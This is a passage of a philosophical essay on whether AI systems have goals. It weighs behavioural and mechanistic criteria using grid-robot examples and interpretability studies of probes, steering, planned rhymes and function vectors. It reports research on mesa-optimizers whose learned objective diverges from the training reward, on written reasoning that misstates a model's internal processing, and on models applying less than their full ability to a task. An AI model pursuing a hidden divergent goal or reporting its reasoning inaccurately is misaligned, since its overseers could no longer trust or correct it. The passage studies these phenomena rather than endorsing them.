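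A random number generator removes this last connection. Suppose engineers leave a robot running overnight and have a generator pick each new target cell. They want the robot to reach whichever cell comes up, but nobody wants it to reach (1,2) in particular. When (1,2) comes up, the robot still goes there, and it takes a different route if its map shows a wall in the way. The engineers' purpose gives the robot the general function of reaching the generated targets, but (1,2) is the goal of these moves because of its role in the search.

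### Options compared in writing

A language model can also choose by predicted outcome. Suppose its prompt contains the grid and an instruction to reach G. The model writes that going left leads away from G, that a wall blocks the direct way on the right, and that a route around the bottom takes five steps. It then moves right. The prompt supplies the target, the options in the text correspond to the partial routes on the planner's list, and the model's predictions correspond to the planner's totals. If the model moves right because of this comparison, then reaching G is the goal of the move under the revised formula. The comparison may have taken only a few seconds, and the model need not have been trained on this target.

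Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that chooses in a similar way. A model trained on human dialogue might predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, and so how the reply would change the conversation. Butlin says the chatbot could then take instrumental actions if it could also evaluate those predicted conversations and use the evaluations to choose its reply.

Comparing alternatives is not enough on its own. Some translation programs use beam search, which develops several candidate sentences at once and compares their probabilities before producing any output. The program doesn't choose between candidates based on what they would bring about, so Butlin denies that beam search is sufficient for agency. A language model that lists three moves and picks the one that sounds most natural would fail the revised formula for the same reason.

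It is also harder to show that the comparison causes the choice in a language model than in A*, whose code shows that the lowest total determines which cell comes next. A language model might settle on moving right before it writes anything and then produce a comparison that supports the move. It might also compare outcomes internally without writing them down. One test would be to edit the written comparison before the model moves, so that it describes a three-step route to G on the left. If the model then goes left, the written prediction influenced its choice. If it still goes right, the edited prediction did not determine the move, although the model might have noticed the error.

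Training matters more here than anything comparable in A*. Both the model's predictions about walls and doors and the options it considers depend on what it has learned. A* adds every open neighbour to its list, but a model may never mention the best route. It may also give weight to safety or politeness even when the number of steps is the only criterion in the prompt. The model's comparison of its written options can explain why it preferred one to another, but its training explains much of how that comparison turned out.

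Goals that an agent sets itself as means fit this account well. Suppose that a door blocks the way, and the model considers fetching the key and looking for another route. It decides to fetch the key because it predicts that the key will open the door. The model then chose the goal of getting the key by comparing predicted outcomes, but it did not choose the goal of reaching G that way. If the model wrote down the plan to visit every corner of the grid without considering what it would achieve, no predicted outcome explains why the model adopted that goal. Each later move can still have reaching the next corner as its goal, if the model chooses the move because it predicts that the move will lead there.

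## Behavioural criteria for goals

We have to know how a robot's program works to establish that it chose its route because the route led to G, but a long tradition in philosophy holds that we can attribute goals without such knowledge. On this view, a system's goals depend on what it does and what it would do in other circumstances, not on its history or internal workings. It follows that a network that perfectly copies a trained agent has the same goals as the original, and that a model that reads a forged record of rewards has the same goals as one that reads a true record with the same wording.

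### The chess computer

In 1971, Dennett considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. A player taking the physical stance would calculate what the currents in the computer's circuits will do, which is impractical. A player taking the design stance would work through the program, assuming that it runs as written. A player taking the intentional stance would assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will pick the best move it can find. This last method is quick, and against a good program it may be the only practical one. The player can use it regardless of who wrote the program or whether anyone trained it. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.

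These views are forms of interpretationism, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that they explain well. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies a closely related account of desire, Robert Stalnaker's, to AI systems. On this account, someone desires an outcome if what they are inclined to do would probably produce it in a world where their beliefs were true. Reaching G can therefore be the goal of the robot that fell into a pit missing from its map, since its moves would have taken it to G if the map had been accurate.

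The robot's fall also fits a desire to reach the pit, combined with an accurate map. One fall can't rule this out, but we could rule it out if the robot still set off for G after somebody moved the pit.

Interpretationists also need a reason to deny goals to the marble in the bowl. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation of behaviour: its predictions are accurate, they cover a wide range of independently specified circumstances, and they are easy to derive. Explaining a falling apple by its desire to fall is easy but predicts very little, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has the desire. An explanation by gravity predicts much more. Gravity also explains the marble better, since the marble will come to rest in a shallow hollow even if a deeper one lies just over the rim.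 If it desired the lowest point, we would expect it to climb out.

An observer can be wrong about goals. Somebody who spent an hour talking to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might conclude that it had beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can predict its behaviour, including its mistakes, better by treating it as a lookup table.

The robot that follows a table of the planner's moves is a harder case. If the table is small, the robot fails when a wall moves, so the table is a better guide to its behaviour than the goal of reaching G. Once the table covers every arrangement of walls, predicting the robot's behaviour from the goal is much easier, and an interpretationist should accept that the robot has that goal.

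### Prompted goals and interpretation

Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. When a model solves a maths word problem, people can predict what it will write by assuming that it wants to solve the problem. Calling it a next-word predictor is accurate, but nobody can use that description to make the same predictions. Some behaviour that no desire explains doesn't defeat the case, since people also shiver and make slips of the tongue.

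One of Lederman and Mahowald's examples involves an intention with no obvious history. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose career in the French Revolution matches Robespierre's. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no text in the training data used it that way. The reference is easy to explain if GPT-4 intended it. The user's intentions might explain it instead, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. The robot with randomly generated targets supports a similar argument about goals, since it heads for cells that nobody specifically wanted it to reach.

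Agents that act over many steps give interpretationists more behaviour to explain. Park and colleagues started one of their simulated townspeople with a written description that gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would connect these conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape.

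Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find similar evidence in coding agents, which break an objective into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when a test fails. They still regard the question as open because the user supplies the agent's goal, many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training, system prompts and user instructions all influence the agent's behaviour with no clear order of priority.

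The first of these complications should matter little to an interpretationist, since interpretationism does not depend on where goals come from. Instability is more serious because it could make behaviour hard to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, ties agency to adapting robustly in pursuit of coherent goals, and points out that language models may respond to irrelevant features of a prompt.

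Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so that a model has the goal of winning while it plays chess but not in another session where it writes poetry. The other is to look for a stable goal that underlies the varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. The first reply suits prompted goals better, because it makes reaching G a goal of the agent in that session. It doesn't help if the agent abandons G when somebody rewords the same request, because its behaviour is then unstable within the kind of session that the goal was meant to explain.

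### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone does not yield a prediction, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

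MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here U is a utility function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the goal, and π is the system's actual policy. D is a choice, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over the policies π_maxent, the sum is over all the choices, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does.

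Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a move towards G and a move away from it, and moves towards G 90% of the time. The best-predicting policy gives those two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas a uniform guess gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the average gain per choice is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats. If nine of the robot's ten choices are towards G, those choices are about 40 times as probable assuming the robot pursues G as they are assuming it chooses at random. A robot that always moves towards G scores 0.69 per choice, the maximum for a choice between two options. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that moves towards its cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

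The measure gives two systems the same score if one avoids an outcome as consistently as the other seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues say that a minus sign could distinguish the two. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If walls seal off G, a robot that drives up to them scores zero for reaching G, although it may score well for getting close to G.

A prompted model's score depends on whether the measured outcome includes the instruction. Suppose the prompt names G or H with equal probability, and the model moves towards the named cell 90% of the time. Someone who records only where the model goes will see it move each way equally often, so its score for reaching G will be zero. Its score for reaching whichever cell the prompt names is 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the target variables for such systems.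 The model's movement has a constant relation to the prompt, as the chameleon's colour does to its background, but the model doesn't need a history of selection to establish that relation.

### Would the system adapt?

A goal can predict what a system normally does even if the system doesn't have that goal. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

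Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gives the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left more often than not, and the mouse can learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will change its choice. It will also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

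A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese, changes to the ice should stop mattering once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. Similarly, if somebody unlocks the door, tells the key-fetching agent and changes nothing else, an agent that wanted the key only to reach G will ignore the key.

Whether something counts as an agent by this test can depend on what we include in the system. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same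 way. Once training stops, the policy won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Butlin, by contrast, counts the system as an agent even after training stops, because of its past.

This makes the system's origin relevant again. Kenton and colleagues ask what the process that created the system would have produced if actions had had different effects, whereas an etiologist asks which actual effects explain why the policy exists.

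A language model can pass the test without further training, because it can learn about a change from its context. If we add to the prompt that the left and right controls are reversed, and the model reverses its moves, it has adapted with the same weights. The planner adapts when somebody adds a wall to its map, whereas the table-following robot adapts only when somebody rewrites the table's entries. Yet the map and the table are both stored data, and we have to know how each program uses its data to count the first edit as supplying information and the second as rebuilding the robot. The test therefore measures behaviour but relies on some knowledge of the system's internal workings.

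### Separating goals from ability

A system may miss a target because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't capable of reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart by asking how much of its ability a model applies to a goal in its prompt. Their measure is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π0]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π0])

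E[R_π] is the model's average result, E[R_π0] is the average result of choosing at random, and E[R_π*] is the best average result that the model's abilities allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model may measure as often as it likes. With four blocks to choose from, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it is capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A less capable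 model that could average only 16 cm, and does so, scores 1.

The researchers estimated each model's ability by giving it the parts of a task separately. For example, they asked it to find the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate how well it would choose blocks if it measured as carefully in the larger task. Other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of similar height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without being told the blocks' heights. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five.

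No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the tasks that required measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and longer contexts did not explain the drop in performance. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

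The models are now far out of date, but the distinction matters for any system. A low score does not show what the model was doing instead of pursuing the stated goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that training to keep answers short or finish tasks promptly could compete with careful measurement. The score also depends on the estimate of ability. If a model measures well when that is the whole task but doesn't see that measuring would help it build the tower, poor planning could look like a lack of effort. But the researchers checked the records and found that the models nearly always understood what the tasks required.

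### Testing the marked square

One can test each of the four systems in the grid against behavioural criteria by changing its situation and seeing whether it still acts in ways that suit the supposed goal.

| System | Supposed goal | Change | Behaviour that supports the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Reach G | Block the usual route and show this in the prompt | It takes another route to G |
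| Model that infers its target | Reach the rewarded cell | Make the records show rewards in a different cell | It heads for that cell |
| Agent facing a locked door | Get the key as a means to G | Unlock the door and tell the agent | It ignores the key |
| Route planner | Reach the entered cell | Add a wall to the map | It finds another route |

The planner easily meets the behavioural criteria, although it has no training. The prompted model meets them to the extent that its behaviour reliably fits them. The random grids of Arghal and colleagues already vary the walls and the position of G, so success across many of them is better evidence than one successful walk.

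For the model that infers its target, the change distinguishes pursuit of a reward from imitation. In the two-button task, only the model that learned from its own presses would pass such a test. The model that read examples might still have the goal of pressing the right-hand button, and swapping the buttons' positions could test for that.

A self-set goal can also meet the behavioural criteria, even if it serves no other purpose. If an agent announces that it will visit every corner, and then finds ways around new obstacles to do so, its behaviour is evidence that it has that goal. A behavioural account can therefore count visiting the corners as what the agent is trying to do, whereas an etiologist who derives the agent's functions from training has to treat the announcement as a failed attempt to help it reach G.

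### Too many goals

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock fits the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. If all outcomes are equally good, any behaviour is optimal. If an observer chooses the goal afterwards, a robot that wandered through twenty cells has succeeded perfectly at visiting those cells in that order.

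But a goal invented to fit one walk doesn't help predict the next, so it fails Lederman and Mahowald's requirement of wide predictive power. MEG gives a score of zero to a goal on which all outcomes are equally good, because such a goal predicts behaviour no better than a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues avoid goals invented to fit the behaviour by measuring outcomes in the world instead of the system's own actions. If they allowed goals about actions, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation could get the maximum score. These restrictions work, but someone has to choose which outcomes to measure.

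Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. To attribute agency, an observer must decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. These decisions make up a reference frame, and they conclude that no system has agency independently of one. For example, the route-planning robot's target comes from outside the system if we draw the boundary around the robot, but from inside it if we include the user who typed the coordinates.

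A behaviourist can accept that goals depend on a frame of reference without making them a matter of opinion. The speed of a train also depends on a frame, but once we choose one, a measurement of the speed can be right or wrong. The comparison is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even a formal definition of an agent's frame to later work. Dennett's proposal to choose the description that predicts best rules out some frames but doesn't always leave only one.

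Even within a frame, behaviour can fit several goals. If G is in the top right corner of every test grid, a robot that seeks G and a robot that seeks the corner will act alike until somebody moves G. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a MEG score applies only to the situations tested. They also prove that means can look like ends. If an agent's early moves affect whether it reaches G only through whether it gets the key, those moves will score at least as high for getting the key as for reaching G. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can then separate the two by breaking the connection between means and end. But nobody can carry out every possible test. And if two goals would lead to the same behaviour in all of them, an interpretationist has to say there is no fact about which one the system has.

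A related difficulty is that vague goals can lower a policy's MEG. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, then enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The policy's MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the specified one predicted its moves better.

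An agent prompted to go to any corner may always choose the nearest one, so its behaviour also fits the more specific goal of reaching that corner. Sealing off that corner could help distinguish the two goals, because an agent with the broader goal would then go to another. There may be no such test for an instruction to find a *good* place to stop, because the wording and the agent's dispositions may both leave open which places count as good.

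## Mechanistic criteria for goals

Mechanistic criteria attribute a goal to a system if one of its internal states represents an outcome and steers its choice of actions towards that outcome. For example, the route planner's code stores the coordinates of a target and contains nothing about corners, so we can tell without moving G that the planner is heading for G and not for the corner that G happens to occupy. Under these criteria, two systems can behave alike in every test and still have different goals.

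### Optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict criterion of this kind, defining an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it was optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. This is close to the distinction between function and goal, but a goal in their sense doesn't need a history.

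The route planner satisfies the definition because it searches through routes and prefers short ones that end at the target. Anyone can find both the search and the preference in a few lines of code. The robot that follows a table of the planner's moves is not an optimizer, even if the table is complete.

Training a neural network is also a search, for weights that do well by some measure of reward or error. But the resulting network need not search for anything. Training optimized AlexNet to classify images, but AlexNet simply computes an answer for each image it receives. A network that plays a game might likewise have learned only rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues compare such networks to plants, which evolved useful responses but aren't trying to achieve anything.

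If training produces a network that runs its own search, *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may go to the red objects. Its goal is the objective its search uses, even if training rewarded a different one.

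This criterion reverses two of Butlin's verdicts. The planner is an optimizer, although Butlin denies that it is an agent. Butlin counts DQN as an agent, but it is not an optimizer if it only looks up the values of its available moves. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. A weaker criterion, requiring only a represented outcome that steers behaviour, would include many more systems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of bringing a room to 70 degrees.

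### A log of goals

Chalmers proposes to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as *the agent is at G*. A system might take this proposition to be true, give it a probability of 0.5 or have it as a goal, and these states would affect its behaviour very differently. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is therefore not enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to.

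Chalmers calls the long-term aim thought logging. A separate program would take a full description of an AI system's computations, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they change. For the agent at the locked door, the log might contain the goal of being at G, then a judgement that the door is locked, then the goal of having the key.

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from standing ones. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and standing attitudes in its weights. The prompted model's weights are the same wherever G is, so a log of its standing attitudes might include following instructions but could not include reaching this particular square. That goal would have to appear in the activations.

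Current methods are better at finding something like beliefs than goals. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Researchers have trained probes on a network that plays the board game Othello to predict which squares hold black or white pieces. They could do this because they knew the position of every piece. To train a probe for goals, they would need examples labelled with the system's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to get these without independent information about the goals.

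Using the prompted goal as a label may not solve this problem, because a probe trained on such labels may learn only to detect which square the prompt names. It could detect that even in a model that does not act on the instruction.

A model sometimes states its goals in its written reasoning, but Chalmers notes that this reasoning is often an inaccurate and incomplete record of the model's internal processing. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats one kind of inaccuracy as evidence of hidden planning. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an argument that leads to that answer. The paper infers that the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the argument.

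### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe can succeed even if the network does not use what the probe reads. Suppose two numbers in a network, *a* and *b*, are both 1 whenever the network is about to move left and both 0 whenever it is about to move right, but only *a* influences the move. A probe that reads *b* predicts every move correctly, yet changing *b* has no effect. To show that a state drives action, researchers have to change that state while keeping the input the same and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

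In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of what its moves would do.

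For each square, Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict from 32 activations whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when they reached an obstacle. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

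They then changed the plans. A probe has a vector w_k for each prediction k, and the researchers added this vector to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

They tested this on 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes. They added the vector for "never" along the short way and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. When they changed the network's third layer, the agent took the long way and solved the puzzle in 98.8% of cases. Random vectors of similar size did this in 27.8% of cases on average, though their results varied widely. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, and succeeded in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1% with random vectors. The gap for the box puzzles was smaller in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

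Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design more closely and found that it stores its plans in particular channels, each holding one number for every square. For example, a high number in one channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 such channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

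Changing the channels for the agent's movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, compared with only 20.7% for changing the activations along a probe's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In the example of a and b, a probe that reads both numbers is accurate, but part of any change in its direction is wasted on b.

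Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of the network's search algorithm. The network's weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and remove it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Its objective differs slightly from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. The plan channels do not record the length of a route, and the network tends to choose short routes only because they join up sooner.

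The network certainly searches, but it is less clear that it has an *explicit* objective like A*'s. Some channels mark the targets, but the numbers that seem to score the routes are the same ones that store them. The interventions changed routes and moves, not the targets, so they are more direct evidence that a plan steers the agent than that a represented goal does. An etiologist can accept that the network has the goal of getting boxes onto targets, because reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so. The network does resemble the prompted model in one respect, because it gets the positions of the targets from its current input, the board.

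### A word chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a small example of a language model with a goal that nobody had given it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The prompt required a rhyme but didn't specify that word.

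To see how the model arrived at it, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network from simpler components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

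*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning a word only if the model represents the word in advance and this representation affects everything it writes leading up to that word. Otherwise the model may be improvising, by writing most of a line and then choosing a rhyme.

Other models meet this standard less well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme. The larger models changed the final word, but the rest of the line did not fit the new rhyme much better. Given the rest of that line without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The represented word therefore influenced the end of the line more than the words leading up to it.

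Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, so they can miss differences between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions to the other rhyme, though that figure comes from only five pairs of poems with 20 completions each. It had almost no effect on the other two models, which kept using the last word of the first line instead of the information at the line break.

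### Tasks that move between contexts

A prompt can also convey a task through examples. If it pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and then gives "early", the model should answer "late". *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how Todd and colleagues looked for an internal state that carries such a task. They identified the parts of the model's attention layers, called heads, that mattered most for the task. They then averaged each head's output over many examples and added the averages together. The sum, called a function vector, causes the model to perform the task when it is present in the activations.

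Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick moved a similar state from one prompt to another. As Williams explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, they extracted the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when a model answers a question about capitals. Adding this vector while the model processed "China" produced "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" produced "Mogadishu". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, and in others it only made the right city more likely.

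Lindsey and colleagues took the features for finding a synonym from an English prompt and used them to replace the features for finding an opposite in English, French and Chinese prompts. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, although the synonym features had to be about six times as active as normal.

These experiments kept the weights fixed, so they are good evidence that context can create a state that determines which task a model performs. Such a state resembles a goal because it determines which answers would be right. But the model that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" need not compare possible answers or predict their effects. The vector may be more like an operation the model applies than an outcome it pursues. Friedman and Duede report that Williams has compared function vectors and planned words with human intentions. These representations can be abstract and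 can concern words at least ten places ahead, but there is less evidence that they commit the model to one option in the way that intentions commit a person.

Editing the current aim of an agent partway through a task would be more useful. Arghal and colleagues decoded the location of the goal square from their model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested both decoding and editing. From activations late in an agent's reasoning, the researchers could predict fairly well how firmly it had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But when they added a direction associated with a particular action, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. This doesn't rule out that the agent uses the decoded state, because the researchers changed only certain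 layers and directions and had no direction known to work on this model.

### What makes a state represent an outcome?

Changing a system's behavior by intervening on an internal state doesn't prove that the state represents an outcome. Turning a steering wheel changes where a car goes, but the angle of the wheel doesn't represent a destination. A mechanistic criterion for goals therefore needs a theory of representation, and many such theories appeal to history.

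Chalmers groups most theories of representation around two ideas, information and use. Information-based theories hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. This works well for perception but badly for goals, which usually concern something that hasn't happened. The planner's stored coordinates correlate with what the user typed, not with the robot being at G. Use-based theories hold that a state represents X if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. This suits goals better, but Chalmers notes that these theories often leave content indeterminate.

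Another approach looks for structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Williams points out that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. For a correspondence to matter, the frog's brain must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the closeness of the match must help explain the frog's success at some task.

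We then have to know what the task is. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard, and a language model still gives Warsaw as the capital. The model is wrong if its task is to state the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams favours identifying the task by what stabilised the model's dispositions, so the answer depends on whether its training included human judgements or only text prediction.

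The mechanistic criterion may therefore still depend on history through its theory of representation. It may also be circular. The criterion uses what a state represents to identify the goal, and the goal determines what counts as success. If success also determines what the state represents, we need another way to define success, such as the system's history. Williams mentions that Jacqueline Harding instead stipulates the task. That is reasonable for an investigator who wants to know whether a state helps a model answer geography questions, but it would make a system's goal depend on which task the investigator chose.

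A defender of the mechanistic criterion can appeal to the planner's present causal role. Entering the coordinates of each of the 16 open cells in turn makes the robot head for 16 different places, and neighbouring coordinates send it to neighbouring cells. A mapping from the coordinates to asteroids would not explain where the robot goes. The way the sensors, map and wheels work now explains its movements, regardless of how they came to work that way. In an identical building elsewhere, the same coordinates would send the robot to a different place, so what they represent depends on the robot's present surroundings, but this dependence does not require a selection history. Chalmers suggests either including the surroundings in the facts available to an interpreter or attributing only content that depends on the system's internal states.

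This reply is less complete for a language model that moves through a simulated grid. The state that steers the model might represent being at G or receiving a message that the task is finished. We could test which it represents by sending the message early, but a state's present causal role may not be enough to decide between every such pair of interpretations.

One compromise is to explain a system's general ability to represent things by its history, and its particular goals by its current mechanism. English words have long histories, but a new sentence can describe something that no earlier sentence described. Similarly, training may explain why a model's internal states can represent squares and directions at all. Reaching G would then be its goal because a new combination of those states now steers its moves. Unlike Millikan's theory, this account doesn't require the model to have inherited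 the function of reaching G. An etiologist could still make the weaker claim that nothing can represent an outcome without some relevant history. Even that claim is doubtful if the planner's coordinates represent cells simply because of how the robot now uses them.

### Why internals need behaviour

Friedman and Duede criticise the common practice of listing the standard features of a belief, desire or intention and then searching a language model for an internal state that has them. They argue that this can't rule out rival explanations without evidence from behaviour in varied circumstances. For example, people can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence, so we tell them apart by varying the stakes and the evidence. Training a probe to distinguish true sentences from false ones doesn't test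 for this difference.

An example from neuroscience involves weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to find objects in the dark. Researchers studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after observing how the fish caught prey that such broad signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

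The same problem affects the planned rhymes. If a model settles on one word but a rejected alternative still influences the line it writes, the model may seem uncommitted to its choice. Friedman and Duede reply that people also carry out plans in ways that keep a second option open.

Their argument shows that we need behaviour as evidence of a goal, but not that a goal consists in behaviour. Suppose that adding a vector makes an agent at A turn right. The vector might encode the goal of reaching G or only a tendency to turn right. If we block the path on the right and the same vector makes the agent reach G by going left, the first explanation is much better. We learn what the vector encodes from the agent's behaviour, and we know that the vector is responsible because adding it changed that behaviour.

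Researchers could add an intervention of this kind to the behavioural test of unlocking the door. They could record the activations when an agent at a locked door writes that it should get the key, and copy them into a run in which the door is open. If the agent fetches the key anyway, the copied state makes it seek the key for its own sake rather than as a means to G.

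## Whether a goal without a history can be failed

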